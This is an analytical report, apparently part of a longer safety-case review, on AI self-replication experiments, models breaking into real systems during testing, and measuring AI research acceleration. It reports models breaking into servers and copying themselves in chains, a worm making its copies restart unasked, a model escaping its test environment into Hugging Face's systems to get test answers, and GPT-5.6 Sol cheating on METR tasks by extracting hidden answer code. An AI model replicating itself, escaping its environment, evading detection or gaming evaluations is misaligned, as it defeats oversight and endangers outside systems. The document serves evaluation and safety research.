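The first end-to-end studies gave the model access to the machine it had to copy itself to. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* describes an experiment at Fudan University in Shanghai with two open-weight models, one from Meta with 70 billion parameters and one from Alibaba with 72 billion. Over ten trials, Meta's model produced a separate, working copy 50% of the time and Alibaba's 90%. The models dealt with missing files and software conflicts, in some cases by restarting the system. Air and colleagues report that a later Fudan study by Pan and colleagues reached 70% with a model of 32 billion parameters.

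The researchers told the models to copy themselves and supplied the harness, so the results show only that such models can get a copy running on a machine that somebody has given them. They don't show whether the models would try to do this without being told.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested whether a model could also gain access to the machine on its own. They put a model on one server and told it to break into a second and install a complete working copy of itself there. The second server had suitable processors, a web application with one deliberate flaw, login details stored where an intruder would find them, and no defences. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

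OpenAI's GPT-5 failed in all 47 attempts and GPT-5.1 in all 85, but GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, succeeded in 12 of 36. For the other models, the number of attempts that reached each stage shows where they failed:

| Model | Attempts | Broke in | Copied the parameters | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
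| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |

These counts leave out refusals, which is right for a measure of ability. GPT-5.4 refused 46 times, and counting those refusals as failures would have lowered its success rate from 33% to 15%.

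The Claude results show how quickly models can start to succeed at a step they used to fail. Opus 4 broke in every time but seldom copied the parameters across. Six months later, Opus 4.5 usually copied them but seldom got the copy to respond to prompts. Opus 4.6 usually did both. In May 2025, a developer could have argued that such models hardly ever copy the parameters. By November the developer would have needed a different argument, and by February no argument based on failing this test would have worked.

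The 81% is how often Claude installed a different model on a server it had broken into, not how often it copied itself. Palisade does not have the parameters of closed models, so the Claude and GPT models installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model whose files take up about 119 gigabytes. To copy itself, Claude would first have to get its own parameters from Anthropic, and the experiment did not test that step.

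The Qwen models, by contrast, copied themselves. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different flaw each time. The run took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. This run meets the stricter criterion of chain replication, in which each copy makes the next.

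A chain of copies that succeeds once may still be unreliable. In a separate series with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. The researchers restarted each stage from a saved success. With only one try per copy, a chain of three would have succeeded about once in a thousand attempts ($0.19 \times 0.09 \times 0.06 \approx 0.001$).

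Success against an easy target is less impressive than success against a hard one, but failure is more informative, because a model that cannot replicate to a flawed, undefended server is unlikely to replicate to a defended one. GPT-5.1's 85 failures are therefore better evidence of inability than 85 failures against a bank would be, although with no successes in 85 attempts, its true success rate could still be a few per cent.

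This reasoning has two limits. The test covers only one route, so a model that fails to break into a computer might still rent one. The experiment can also be unintentionally harder than reality. Air and colleagues attributed most of the Qwen models' failures after the break-in to transfers timing out or the model filling its context window, rather than to a lack of ability. A better harness might fix both problems.

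### Multiplying the steps of one chain

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) reported rates for every stage of replication. They built a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and let an open-weight model from 2025, running on a single data-centre processor, choose its attacks. They withheld many of the details and released the worm only inside an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, each with at least one weakness. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines per run and reached as many as seven generations.

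Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI, summarises the stages as follows. The worm found the weakness in about 80% of attempts, then gained control in about 53%, then copied itself in 88%. Together these make

$$0.80 \times 0.53 \times 0.88 \approx 0.37,$$

so about 37% of attempts succeeded from start to finish.

This multiplication is valid only if each rate is calculated from just the attempts that passed the previous stage. Guan and colleagues calculate the second rate from attempts that had already found the weakness, and the third from machines the worm already controlled, so the condition holds. Their overall figures are consistent with this. The worm found the weakness in 82% of all attempts and gained control in 44%, which is close to the 43% given by multiplying 82% by 53%. Multiplying 82%, 44% and 88% would give 32%, which is too low because the 44% already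 accounts for the failures to find the weakness.

If the worm can try three times, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - 0.37)^3 \approx 0.75.$$

But some machines were much harder to take over than others, so the tries were not independent. The worm gained control of the easiest machine in every attempt and of the hardest in about 2%. After a failed try, the machine is more likely to be one of the hard ones, so the next try is less likely to succeed. If we use the study's separate rate for each machine and an 88% success rate for the final stage on every machine, at least one of three tries succeeds about 67% of the time on average, and about 5% of the time on the hardest machine.

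Attempts on the same machine can also affect each other. A failed attack sometimes left the target unusable, which made the next attack harder, while passwords that one copy found helped the others. A safety case that uses a success rate per attempt must therefore include how many attempts a system would get and how much the targets vary.

Most of the worm's copies also lacked the model's parameters, so they were incomplete by Air and colleagues' definition. In the main experiment, the copies sent their requests to a shared pool of models because the researchers had too few processors to give each network its own. In a separate test, the researchers gave the worm control of machines with suitable processors. It got a copy running in 30 of 32 attempts when the copy could use the shared pool, and in 22 of 32 when the copy had to run its own model. If that second success rate held after a real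 break-in, about 30% of attempts would produce a self-sufficient copy, and only on machines with suitable processors, which made up five of the 33 in the network.

The worm relied heavily on its harness. Guan and colleagues found that the model kept making errors when it installed copies unaided, so they gave it tools that handled most of the installation, and the 88% rate was measured with those tools. They point out that earlier evaluators had dismissed models of this size as too weak to replicate. If the model had failed a test without the harness, that result would have been misleading about the worm, even though it was accurate for the model alone.

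Neither this study nor Palisade's tested whether copies could persist while a defender tried to remove them. In two of Guan and colleagues' runs, the worm set a copy to restart automatically if somebody stopped it, although it hadn't been instructed to. This would help against a technician who closes a program, but it is little evidence that copies could survive for weeks while people search for them.

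### How small a replicating model can be

A model that needs data-centre processors can spread to few machines. On October 12, 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether models could spread through cheap household devices instead. Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (2026), a Czech report, lists the five steps the study considered: find a device, gain the right to run programs on it, transfer the model, start it there and repeat.

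Small models did well at some of these steps. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, a model with 9 billion parameters set up the software to run a model on eight of nine types of hardware. Its success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when it could pass notes from one generation to the next, Volný reports. The researchers also spread a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens, or fragments of words, per second, so a thousand tokens, roughly a page and a half of text, would take 43 minutes.

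None of the small models completed the whole sequence by itself. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (2026) reports that models with under 30 billion parameters could do the steps but struggled to finish the sequence. UK AISI had this gap in mind when it declined to infer replication from success on every component.

GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, was the only open-weight model that completed the chain. In a network of eight simulated Android devices, it reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), the researchers had left the devices open, so the model hardly had to break in, and Anthropic calls the result an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model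 on each device instead of copying itself. As Tom's Hardware stresses, the study did not show that a small model can replicate on consumer hardware.

For such devices, a developer can therefore still argue inability by comparing the smallest model that can complete the chain with the largest model that the devices can run. As long as the first is larger, models cannot spread through these devices without outside computing power. Anthropic estimates that small models will reach the necessary level by the end of 2026 if they improve at their historical rate. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with the open ones it is warning about, but the experiments with Qwen also show small models improving. Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy in Palisade's test, while its successor of the same size did so in 13% of attempts.

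### Soft targets, large files and visible traffic

Security specialists have good reasons to doubt that these experiments would work outside a laboratory, and the researchers concede many of them. Air and colleagues note that, unlike their targets, real applications have firewalls and intrusion detection, and seldom store login details in such a convenient place. They also named the target in advance, whereas a real agent would have to search the internet for reachable servers with a usable flaw and powerful enough processors. They think this search is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory. Guan and colleagues likewise used no antivirus or active firewall software, and any machine in their network could reach any other.

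Some real devices are just as easy to break into. Criminals using ordinary software hijacked more than two million devices, mostly Android television boxes, to form a network called Kimwolf. Some of these devices had left the factory with an unprotected way in. The worm also gained control in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines with flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. It used published descriptions of the flaws that its harness looked up. Owners who are slow to install updates would be exposed in the same way.

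Small models weaken the objection that models are too large to spread easily. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, and even Qwen3.5-122B, at 119 gigabytes, takes more than two and a half hours to transfer at 100 megabits per second. But in Palisade's test, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B did better than Qwen3.5-122B, 33% against 19%, and needed one data-centre processor instead of two. Air and colleagues say that a model the size of Qwen3.6-27B also fits on the best consumer graphics cards.

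The first two objections are stronger together. The devices easiest to break into are too weak to run a capable model at a useful speed, and the machines that can run one are rarer and usually better guarded. Even many copies on weak devices would have little computing power in total. Anthropic estimates, according to Volný, that a network the size of Kimwolf could hold about 133,000 copies of the model it ran on the television boxes, with the combined power of at most about 40 leading data-centre processors. Those copies could still be a nuisance and hard to remove, but they would fall far short of a fleet of fast, capable agents. The combined objection will weaken as small models become more capable, so it needs rechecking with each generation.

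Copying a model involves large transfers, busy processors and network scans, which defenders can look for. Guan and colleagues made no attempt to hide their worm, which left consistent traces and took about five days to reach half the network. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI, and that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies take a median of ten days to notice an intruder.

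On household devices, both the spread and the response would be slower. Volný gives 28 to 51 hours for the smaller model to set itself up. For the response, La Nouvelle Tribune cites Mirai, an earlier network of hijacked devices. When internet providers quarantined infected customers, 92% of the infections disappeared within 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customers.

The formula for population growth from the previous section gives the success rate a replicating model would need at these clean-up rates. If copies disappear at a steady rate and 92% are gone after 14 days, the average copy lasts about 5.5 days. At two days per attempt, it can make about 2.8 attempts to replicate, so the population grows only if more than about 36% of attempts succeed. With the slower clean-up, the average copy lasts 10.4 days and the threshold falls to about 19%.

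Monitoring and quarantine are defences outside the model, so this calculation, the objections about traffic, and the parts of the first objection about firewalls belong in a control argument. The limits on what a small model can do are properties of the model itself.

### The intrusions of 2026

In 2026 models also broke into systems that no researcher had prepared for them. In July, one of OpenAI's models got out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The software developer Willison (2026) writes that it was trying to get the answers to its test. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which its models compromised real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner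 had left the test environment connected to the internet.

These incidents are strong evidence that a model can get into outside machines. Nobody had planted a flaw or arranged the login details for the model, so the objection that test targets are too easy does not apply in the same way. The developer of a comparable model can no longer plausibly rule out replication on the grounds that the model could never enter an outside machine. However, the incidents do not provide a success rate. They occurred in only six of 141,006 runs, but the models in the other runs were mostly doing what the test asked, and nobody knows how many would have got in had they tried.

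Breaking into a server is also only one step of replication. In Palisade's experiment, Opus 4 broke in on all 36 attempts but produced only two working copies. The intruder in the Hugging Face incident wanted test answers and had no need to install a model on the server it entered, so the incident doesn't show whether it could have. A closed model would also have to obtain its own parameters, which are on its developer's computers, and breaking into another company doesn't help it get them.

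A developer also could not count a lack of replication in these incidents as evidence of inability unless the models had tried to replicate. Searches of past records can miss incidents too. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, a January intrusion involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

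## Testing whether a system speeds up AI research

Testers can judge an attempt at replication by checking whether the copied model answers requests on one machine. Research acceleration is harder to measure because the speed of research also depends on a company's staff and computers, and nobody can observe how fast the company would have moved without AI. Testers therefore measure something easier to observe, such as a model's score on a research task, and infer the speedup from it.

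AI can speed up research by doing researchers' work in their place or by helping them work faster while they stay in charge. Either can be enough to meet Anthropic's threshold. In most tests the model works alone, so a poor result is evidence that it could not replace researchers. It is much weaker evidence that the model could not speed them up, since a model that cannot finish a project might still save researchers half their time on it.

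### Research tasks with a score

RE-Bench, by Wijk and colleagues, was an early attempt to compare models with human experts on research work. People and models work on seven machine learning engineering problems under time limits, and a program scores their results. In METR's early tests, agents often solved simple, low-cost tasks faster than people but fell behind as budgets grew and tasks got harder, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At the time, a developer could argue from such results that its models could not replace researchers, who spend months on a problem.

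METR now combines results on many tasks into a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the procedure. METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to about a day, and records how often it completes each one. It then fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

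$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls as $t$ grows. When $t$ equals $h$, that chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon refers to how long people would take, and that the model may be much quicker. A horizon of ten hours therefore does not mean that the model can run for ten hours.

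The steepness of the curve matters as much as the horizon. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated from other benchmark results that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model from early 2026, would have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours and an 80% horizon of about 6 hours. Those two estimates imply a steepness $\beta$ of about 0.73. On the same curve, the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of four or five minutes, but 10% of the time on tasks of about 800 hours, or twenty working weeks.

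The last figure is far outside the data, since METR's longest task takes 30 hours. But it shows why the 50% horizon can be misleading as evidence that a system lacks a capability. A company that can easily tell good results from bad ones could run ten attempts and keep the one that worked.

Between 2019 and 2025, METR's 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, which multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which multiplies the horizon by 17 in a year. Todd also sees faster growth after 2024, but he found Claude Opus 4.6 only slightly above the trend at a 50% success rate, and on it or just below at 80%. Faster growth in the horizon does not by itself mean that research has sped up. According to Todd, many people expect the horizon to grow faster even if research does not speed up, because a model that can plan and correct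 its errors over several weeks can probably do so over several months.

Time horizons have supported inability arguments in the past. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk step beyond GPT-5 for automating AI research and for rogue replication. Even the top of that range is less than a day's work, far short of a research project.

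By June 2026 this approach had broken down. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The horizon then depended on how METR scored these attempts:

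| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

None of these ways of scoring cheating gives a developer a usable upper limit. If METR counts cheating as failure, it in effect assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows. If METR counts it as success, it credits the model with an ability the model did not show. Excluding the attempts avoids both mistakes, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

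METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It inferred from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities that the model was not far beyond its competitors. The conclusion therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that those competitors are below the threshold. OpenAI also had the right to approve the text, although METR says this changed none of its conclusions.

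METR has since tried to measure research ability in money, using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a model and a person achieve the same improvement. The model is cheaper than the person only below that budget. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500.

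Six models then each tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

These results are less reassuring than they look, because Anthropic's threshold allows models to cost about five times as much as the staff they replace. If Opus 4.8 spent its full $10,000, it paid about $6,700 for each 1% gain, or 2.7 times the human price. On cost alone, it would have met the condition for this task, although METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain. The better reason to doubt that it could replace researchers is that agents tend to fall behind when they have more to spend.

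### Whole research projects

Automatically scored tasks leave out much of what researchers do, such as deciding what evidence would settle a question or noticing that an approach has failed. To test this kind of work, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents could not look up the answers, and the papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, could judge the results in detail.

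An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of two research questions for six days, including a one-day extension. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect that a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike its training data. The agent had $3,000 for its own use of the model, further credit for processors and full internet access, and it could send drafts to several AI reviewers. The human authors then graded both papers as if for the conference and rejected them, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

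The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty processor set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. People stepped in only for matters such as passwords, a bug in the harness, the extension and a request for clearer writing. The team had surveyed eleven colleagues beforehand, and nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

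The two agents failed in their judgement. Both started with ideas close to those of the human authors, but dropped them after trying them on small or artificial datasets. One had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The AI reviewer built into the harness never accepted a draft, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One human reviewer called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no such signal exists. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

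Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness and saw nearly all the same failures. This result supports METR's judgement that the model would not enable fully automated research, and it is more direct evidence than METR had.

However, the study is based on only two papers, which cannot represent AI research as a whole. The graders belonged to the research team, knew that a machine had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Two other team members, Kapoor and Narayanan, had previously argued that AI might slow science down. Bias probably did not decide the outcome, because the scores were low and the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections.

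Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. Much of it may consist of improving results on known measures, which agents are better at. For example, Prime Intellect reported that agents in a large automated search beat its human baseline on the NanoGPT speedrun. If most progress comes from such work, an agent that fails to write a good paper could still do much of what advances AI.

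Because the agents succeeded at engineering, a researcher who chose the question, noticed the dead ends and left the rest to an agent would avoid most of the failures in this study. A developer can therefore cite rejected papers as evidence that a model cannot replace researchers, but not that it cannot speed up their work.

### Whether people work faster

A randomised trial can measure how much AI helps people who still direct the work. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes one that METR ran in 2025 with 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for years. The developers listed tasks from their own work, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Most used a coding tool with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

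The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to speed them up by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had sped them up by 20%.

Those models are now far behind the frontier, so we can no longer use the trial to judge whether AI slows developers down. METR (2026) reported newer data on how AI speeds them up. The gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured still matters, because companies continue to ask their staff how much AI helps.

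Trials like this become harder to run as the tools improve. Developers who depend on AI may refuse to take part if they have to do half of their tasks without it, or may leave out the tasks on which it helps them most. Either would make the trial underestimate the speedup. A small measured speedup can only support an inability argument if the researchers also show who declined and which tasks participants left out.

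Even an accurate measurement of coding speed does not show how fast research is moving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produced more code. Anthropic called this an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a process helps only until another part becomes the limit.

### What the companies report about themselves

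Only AI companies can see how fast their own research is moving, so outsiders depend heavily on what they publish. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were below its AI research threshold, using a staff survey as part of its evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions and their lack of detail, and cited its own research on how badly people answer such questions.

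METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of it. This is the more serious criticism, because better surveys would not fix it. For its review, METR saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, so it had more information than an ordinary reader.

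Anthropic came to rely on staff opinion because its models had become too capable for its tests. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi complains that models now do so well on the company's autonomy tests that the results can't distinguish one model from the next, and that Anthropic relies on impressions instead. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers and did not cross its threshold for acceleration.

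Anthropic reached a similar conclusion for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22. Its *System Card* (2026) states that the model was far from replacing the company's researchers and that internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development". This wording does not rule out a short burst at double speed, or a lasting doubling with other causes. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card put the speedup at 1.5× or more. Anthropic's claim that the acceleration had not reached 2× therefore had a fairly small safety margin.

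The card also cites external testing with consistent findings. Before the release, METR (2026) examined whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR tested the model's capabilities over ten business days on five tasks, including a version of the NanoGPT speedrun with a limited budget. METR wrote the summary, but Anthropic could review and edit it. METR stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold, so the testing cannot count as outside confirmation that Anthropic was below its own threshold.

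Anthropic has also directly estimated how much of its AI research and development its models do. In September, it said that Claude led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these figures, and outsiders could not check them against the work.

OpenAI said in the same month that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Neither OpenAI's claim about the intern's level of ability nor the 26% figure, which is a share of work, measures the pace of research.

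### From a share of the work to the pace of research

Amdahl's law gives a way to convert a share of work into a pace. Suppose that AI takes over a fraction $f$ of the time that research used to take and does that part $s$ times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before. If the whole used to take one year, it now takes $(1-f) + f/s$ years, so the pace rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

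If $f$ is 0.26 and $s$ is 5, the pace rises by a factor of 1.26. Even if AI did its part instantly, the remaining 74% would take 0.74 years, so the factor could not exceed $1/0.74$, or 1.35. For the pace to double, $f$ has to be above 0.5. A developer might therefore argue that a model leading 26% of the work cannot have doubled the pace of research.

The argument fails because Anthropic's 26% is not necessarily the $f$ in the formula. First, Claude also helps with work that it does not lead. If it speeds up the other 74% by a factor of 1.5, that part takes 0.49 years, and the overall factor rises from 1.26 to 1.83.

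The formula also requires a share of the time that the work would have taken without AI. A company looking at its current work may instead be measuring a share of the time it takes now. If Claude's part takes 26% of the time now and would have taken five times as long without AI, the work of one year would previously have taken $0.74 + 0.26 \times 5$, or 2.04 years. The same two numbers then give a doubling:

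| What the 26% refers to | Speedup of Claude's part | Speedup of the rest | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time the work would have taken without AI | 5 | none | 1.26 |
| Time the work would have taken without AI | 5 | 1.5 | 1.83 |
| Time the work takes now | 5 | none | 2.04 |

A share of tasks also differs from a share of time, because tasks vary in length. If Claude leads mostly short tasks, its share of the time is smaller than its share of the tasks.

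Other errors make the acceleration look larger than it is. When work takes less effort, people do more of it, including work they would have skipped before. Suppose that researchers complete 100 equally long pieces of work and Claude leads 26 of them, but that without AI they would have skipped 16 of those 26. Claude has then taken over only 10 of the 84 pieces that people would have done anyway, so $f$ is 0.12 and the pace can rise by a factor of at most 1.14, apart from whatever the 16 extra pieces contribute.

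Computing power may also limit the pace. If half of the time it takes to develop a model goes into experiments that AI cannot shorten, $f$ cannot exceed 0.5 and the pace can at most double, however fast the AI works. But AI might also help researchers choose better experiments or run the same ones with less computing power, and either would loosen the limit. The formula is therefore useful for showing what a company would have to assume to calculate a pace from a share, but it does not make 26% an upper bound.

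### The measured doubling at Anthropic

The most direct way to test for acceleration is to measure progress and compare it with an earlier period. METR did this at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, and published its report on November 5. According to thezvi, who quotes the report at length, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and efficiency gains, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews.

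METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). From all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

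METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts METR's estimate of that share at about 80%, again with great uncertainty. If 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. A company could cite that figure to deny an "AI-attributable" doubling, but Anthropic's July threshold requires only a doubling for which automated research is plausibly responsible in large part.

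Staff gave much higher estimates. The Indian Express reported that in informal polls, users of Anthropic's strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not produce an equal gain for the company. By Amdahl's law, even a real twelvefold gain on 52% of the work would raise the overall pace by a factor of only 1.9.

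Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting researchers, and had made few fully autonomous contributions so far. This is consistent with the rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study, although the models were different. It also means METR was right to criticise the omission in May, because research could speed up substantially while the models were still unable to replace researchers.

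Many people did not expect this result. thezvi writes that METR's own team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The data on released models gave these doubts some support, since they could be read as a single jump when Mythos appeared and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The data on unreleased models made that reading much harder to defend. They also help explain why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic gave in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

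METR acknowledges that its result could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and models may improve faster on these than on the rest of research. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. This second possibility matters for Anthropic's threshold, which requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained without significant help from AI. If Anthropic had an earlier period of faster progress, its models could be improving at twice their recent rate and still fall short of the threshold.

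Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold them, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement, as METR says.

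McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions and says that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, though it is hard to say exactly how much. Based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR says the threshold for dramatic acceleration "has already been crossed". Anthropic has promised its own analysis, including where it stands relative to the policy.

An inability argument has to rule out a doubling, and the evidence does not do so. A developer who claims to be below a threshold of two needs the top of the plausible range to be below two, but METR's range extends to three. Even if Cotra's critics argued that the true figure was 1.5, they would have to explain what excludes the higher values. Doubts about the index and the baseline make it less certain that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but they do not show that it is safely below it.

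Past progress is also weak evidence of how much a new model will speed up research. The pace in a given period reflects the models researchers were using at the time, and the benefit appears only when the systems they were building are ready for testing. One of the unreleased models that METR examined finished training only in September or October, so it had little time to affect the results. To show that such a model would not speed up research too much, a developer has to forecast its effect. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

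## Testing whether a system speeds up weapons-relevant science

An AI company can track whether its own research is getting faster, but nobody has comparable records for weapons-relevant science. The work spans biology, chemistry, nuclear physics and several other fields, and a model that is strong in one may be weak in another. Governments keep many of the key facts secret, so a developer may not know how far the research has progressed or whether a model's answer to a sensitive question is correct. Testers rely on harmless proxy tasks because it would be irresponsible to have people build a weapon to find out whether AI helps them.

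Laboratory work is also slow. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that offered participants up to 24,000 hours of laboratory time in total over eight weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models before the trial ended, and the results appeared six months later. A developer that ran such a trial for every model would often get the results after it had replaced the model.

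### Helping novices and helping experts

People with little training might use AI to reproduce known work, while specialists might use it to do something new. The first use is easier to test, because testers know what success looks like and can count how many novices achieve it with and without the model. With new work, nobody has the right answer in advance, so testers have to ask experts whether the model's ideas are original and whether its plans would work.

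Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, follow this division. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September 2026, Anthropic defines a CB-1 model as one that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A CB-2 model can substitute for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. A well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

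CB-2 therefore concerns replacing a specialist rather than speeding one up. A model that halved the time specialists needed might still be below the threshold if the team could not do without them. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an earlier wording focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic calls the change a clarification. But the change makes inability easier to show, because a model that cannot replace a world-leading specialist might still help a team that already has experts.

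Neither CB-2 nor Anthropic's evaluation of research acceleration directly measures how much faster experts could develop weapons. The research acceleration evaluation so far covers only AI research. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged that the model gives limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop weapons, but was uncertain how much it might speed up experts.

### A trial with 153 novices

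Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

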